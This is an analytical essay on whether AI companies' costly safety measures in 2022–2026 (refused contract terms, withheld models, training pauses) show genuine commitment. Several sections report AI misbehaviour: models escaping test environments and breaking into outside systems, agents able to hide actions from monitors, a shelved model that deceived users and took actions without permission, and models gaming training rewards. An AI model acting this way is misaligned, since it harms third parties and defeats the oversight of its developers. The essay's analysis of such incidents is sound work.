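In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million over two years. The two sides fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, and Anthropic insisted on contract terms that limited their use.

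On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier's products from its own work and its contractors'. No American company had received the label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), so Anthropic's managers would have had little basis for estimating how likely it was or how much it would cost.

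The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, against the $33.24 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. The larger risk was that the Pentagon's contractors would stop buying Claude. The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products and set a 30 September deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A contractor has to act only when a contracting officer directs it to in writing, and only in its Pentagon work, but some may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere.

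No public figure shows how many Pentagon contractors left Anthropic. Suppose that they supplied 5% of its revenue and that a quarter of that business left (both figures are invented). At October's run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would lose about $1 billion a year, ten times the yearly value of the agreement. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but it might have grown even faster without the designation.

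Two courts have disagreed about the designation, partly because Hegseth had used two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down his use of one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other by two votes to one. The second law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that a supplier can be one without hostile intent. The exclusion therefore remains in force.

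The rulings also imply different causes for Anthropic's losses. If the California judge is right, the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, so part of the loss came from its public statements. The majority in Washington found that the order had nothing to do with those statements and followed from Anthropic's refusal of one contract term. On that view, losing contractors was part of the cost of refusing the sale.

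The government takes the refusal as a sign that a supplier with its own rules may fail the military at a bad moment. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

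Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians backed Anthropic by urging the full appeals court to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank close to Donald Trump backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about dangerous AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic had given up almost nothing to issue those warnings, but the think tank used them to argue for excluding the company.

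Profit alone does not easily explain this refusal. A company that didn't care about the term could have signed it and kept the customer, and Anthropic kept refusing even after the designation. Its motives may still have been mixed. Many of its staff joined because of its stand on safety, and some might have left if it had conceded. Conceding during the lawsuit would also have meant giving up a case it might win. The refusal was also narrow, since Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use one of its models in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House.

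Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court was likely to grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and started a rush of competing products. Anthropic said it had wanted to avoid setting off such a race.

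CSET treated the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. It thought the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible. The label fits loosely, since Anthropic could stop forgoing that revenue at any time by releasing Claude, as it eventually did.

The cost of the delay depends on whether we count what Anthropic could have expected to lose or what it actually lost. In the summer of 2022 no company had shown that millions of people would use a chatbot, so a sensible forecast of the lost revenue might have been small. In hindsight, Anthropic may have given up the chance to be the name that the public associated with AI, which could have been worth billions of dollars. A critic could still call the delay cheap on the grounds that Anthropic wasn't ready or didn't see a market. Anthropic's forecasts from that summer could show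 how much it expected to lose, but they aren't public.

The delay was also a poor guide to later behaviour, since Anthropic went on to advance the frontier itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking abilities, Gizmodo reported. Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

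Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model to nearly all of its customers, and it has published no estimate of the value of those sales. The loss was smaller than it looks for three reasons. Customers could still buy the older Claude models. Anthropic was short of chips, so it could use the freed capacity to serve those customers. The wait was also short, because by mid-June Anthropic was offering Fable 5, which it says has stronger safeguards than its sister model, Mythos 5.

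The announcement may also have brought in business. A company that describes a model as too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how capable it is, and the firms in Project Glasswing were large potential buyers. But a careless company with a clear lead would usually want to sell its model before a rival caught up. Rivals take a median of about seven weeks to do that, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for longer. Outsiders don't know how many chips a general release would have needed, so they can't tell how much of the apparent caution was due to a shortage of capacity.

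### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks in the summer of 2026 and began selling it in early September. Later that month, the company cancelled the release of the upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 7 August OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, and that it would slow the model's development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and judged that its safeguards were now good enough.

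The condition of this pledge was met, and OpenAI did some of what it had promised. Declaring that the model had reached the threshold went against OpenAI's short-term interest because it triggered extra work. But OpenAI itself measured the model, set the standard for the safeguards and decided when it had met that standard. It was also rewriting the framework at the time. Like Anthropic with Mythos, it could also expect some customers to take "Critical" as a recommendation.

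OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how many weeks it lost or what the delay cost. OpenAI also launched the model with restrictions. It warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and at first it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Customers who find a model awkward to use may buy less of it for months, which could cost more than a short delay.

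OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within limits users had set. The tests also revealed problems with deception, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. The model would sometimes continue a task or turn to outside tools without permission. A day later OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

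| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) | $10 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $10 |
| Cost of an average task on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work | $23.80 | $5.47 |
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 2.4% | 4.3% |

The figures compare Sol with the older Astra, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved. Because customers could still buy Sol and the older Astra, OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in. Existing customers might have spent little more, but OpenAI lost the sales it would have made to buyers switching from a rival for the better model.

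A customer who moved $100 of work from Astra to Sol would pay about $20 for the same number of tokens, so OpenAI would need five times the usage to keep its revenue. But that loss comes from selling a cheaper model, which OpenAI might well have done whether or not it released GPT-6.1 Astra.

Customers would also have noticed the fault. Businesses don't want software that ignores instructions or misreports what it has done, so OpenAI could expect complaints, cancelled contracts and perhaps lawsuits if it sold such a model. A careless company might also have withheld it, or at least repaired it first. The decision looks more like a carmaker holding back a car with bad brakes than like CVS giving up cigarettes. It would have been stronger evidence of care if the model had satisfied customers but endangered other people.

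OpenAI's Sam Altman had already ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 when the company cancelled its next flagship model. The day after the cancellation, he told CNBC that "this is a time to put safety and mission first", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. Putting off the listing made the cancellation easier, because a company about to sell shares would have had more to lose.

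### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, along with four other services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then fairly quickly allowed a restricted version of these runs.

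For two weeks it also stopped *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but on 18 August a significant number of research jobs were still waiting for better security. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. Its products stayed on sale.

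OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The claim is cheap talk in the strict sense, because nobody can check it. More usefully, OpenAI estimated in the same post that its new monitoring, in which automated systems inspect the models' activity for signs of trouble, uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitors.

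A permanent cost of that kind can add up to more than a temporary one. If a company spends $1 billion a year on the work it monitors, a 20% overhead is $200 million a year, slightly more than the loss in the earlier example from releasing a $10 billion model two weeks late. The overhead is also closer to what Quek calls an instalment cost, although OpenAI can quietly reduce the monitoring, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

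On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring caught it quickly, but the model ran for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's procedure, published in August, called for staff to stop a serious case within about an hour of the monitors flagging it, unless they could show it was a false alarm. It is unclear when the two and a half hours began, so this may not have breached the procedure, but the model ran for longer than OpenAI intended.

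OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found ways to escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It first explained this publicly on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had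 decided alone to begin the pause, and it also decided alone that the reason for it was over.

### Anthropic's summer pause

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests.

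Anthropic explained its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused cybersecurity testing of unreleased models by outside testers and, briefly, its own testing. It had also stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built software to detect and block escape attempts. By the time of the post, testing and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for a person to review them, and it is unclear when the last of them restarted.

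Pausing tests is a small sacrifice because tests earn no money. It matters commercially only if it delays a release, and Anthropic didn't say that it had. The pause in training cost more, but Anthropic has published no estimate of the loss and did not name a model that the pause delayed. If Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, it recovered some of the loss immediately.

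News reports conflated the summer pause with an earlier effort that probably cost more. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams had stopped developing new features. According to Anthropic's post, those changes began in April and were mostly over by early summer, before it disclosed any of the incidents. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, moving 150 of them for three months would cost about $38 million, and the features they would have built could have been worth much more.

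Anthropic also froze its training tasks for about a month in April. Staff had been adding new tasks faster than the company could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty and put them back only after repairing them. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards.

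Anthropic took these steps when it faced no public scandal. One break-in had happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, according to its later assessment of the incidents. A company with no interest in safety would still have had some reason to act, because a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is a worse product and a valuable model is worth protecting from thieves. The April work is therefore weak evidence about motive, even though it was probably expensive.

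### How far the pauses were forced

Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a pause over agents that had attacked outside systems. Both companies stopped only after their agents had broken into other people's computers. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in many countries, and a break-in after the company knew of an earlier one would be much harder to defend in court. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Australia's prime minister criticised it for being slow to report an intrusion into a public health portal. Continuing would have added to these problems, so avoided liability offset part of the cost of pausing.

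No public evidence shows that a regulator ordered either company to stop training. But the US government had shown in June that it could restrict a model at very short notice, and the companies had reason to think it might do so again. 3M was in a similar position when it gave up PFOS while officials were preparing to act against it. A company can pause voluntarily, in the legal sense, and still give up little compared with what it expected to lose otherwise.

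After the same incident, even an indifferent company would have closed the hole that let the agents out and restarted as soon as it could. Restraint beyond that point is better evidence of care, so OpenAI's decision to keep its largest run on hold after the two-week pause counts for more than the pause itself. OpenAI said it was waiting for more evidence that its models behaved as intended, as well as for stronger containment. The extra wait was short, though, and outsiders can't tell how long the repairs alone would have taken.

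Anthropic faced different pressures when it began its delay on 30 November, because the delay might help to shape the laws that the company proposed the same day. The delay was to last until at least 11 January 2027, so nobody could know in December whether Anthropic would keep to it.

The two companies' public positions give a further reason for caution about motive. Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". A company that means this would lose less by pausing if its rivals also had to pause, but a company with no particular concern for safety would want the same mechanism if it were tired of an expensive race.

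### Limits that a government imposed

On 12 June 2026 the US government banned foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The next day Anthropic suspended both models for all users. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a group of large American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 was available worldwide from 1 July, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.

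These 18 days cost Anthropic money, but they were neither a pledge nor restraint, because the company had no choice about the ban. The suspension for American users is a partial exception, since the order did not cover them. But Anthropic may have had no quick way to tell them from its other users, in which case it had to suspend everyone to comply. The June losses should therefore not count as a sacrifice for safety.

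Because Anthropic did not choose the timing, its records from those weeks would show what happens when customers suddenly lose its best model: how many switched to an older Claude model, how many went to a rival and how many came back in July. Those figures would allow a much better estimate of the cost of a voluntary delay than any outsider can make, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

Other limits are partly voluntary and partly a response to government pressure. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June asked AI companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before a general release, but compliance was voluntary. A company that agrees to such a request loses some sales but avoids an order that might be stricter. Outsiders would need to know what officials threatened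 to estimate how much the company gave up on balance.

The Pentagon dispute involved both kinds of limit, because Anthropic chose to refuse the contract terms and the government then excluded the company. At least by the appeals court's account, the refusal caused the exclusion, so the resulting loss belongs in the estimate. No comparable refusal preceded the June ban. The government was reacting to what the models could do, although Chatham House presents the ban as a continuation of the government's dispute with the company.

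### The cases against the tests

| Case | Published estimate of cost | Substitute on sale | What came back | Chosen or forced | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude held back, 2022 | None | None from Anthropic | Credit from CSET; value unknown | Chosen | Released in March 2023 |
| Bar on Chinese-controlled firms, 2025 | "Low hundreds of millions" of dollars in revenue; profit unknown | Rivals' models, including Zhipu's | Unknown | Chosen | No known reversal |
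| Pentagon's terms refused, 2026 | Agreement worth up to $200 million; loss of contractors unknown | Rivals' models | Legal and public support; sales unknown | Refusal chosen, exclusion imposed | Exclusion in force; rehearing undecided in late November |
| Mythos Preview held back, April 2026 | None | Older Claude models | Publicity; value unknown | Chosen; chip shortage may have helped | Fable 5 on general sale since July |
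| US ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Older Claude models | Nothing known | Imposed | Lifted on 30 June |
| GPT-6 Astra delayed, August 2026 | None; weeks lost unknown | Older OpenAI models | Unknown | Required by OpenAI's own policy | On sale since early September, with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | None | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Complaints and lawsuits avoided; value unknown | Chosen, but the model was faulty | Later release unknown |
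| OpenAI's pause, summer 2026 | "Great cost", no figure | Products stayed on sale | Liability avoided; value unknown | Followed a break-in; no known order | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | None | Products stayed on sale | Liability avoided; value unknown | Followed an escape; no known order | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | None | Products stayed on sale | Liability avoided; value unknown | Followed break-ins; no known order | Mostly over by 31 August; the rest unknown |
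| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | None | Existing Claude models | Possible influence on new laws; value unknown | Apparently chosen | Due to last until at least 11 January 2027 |
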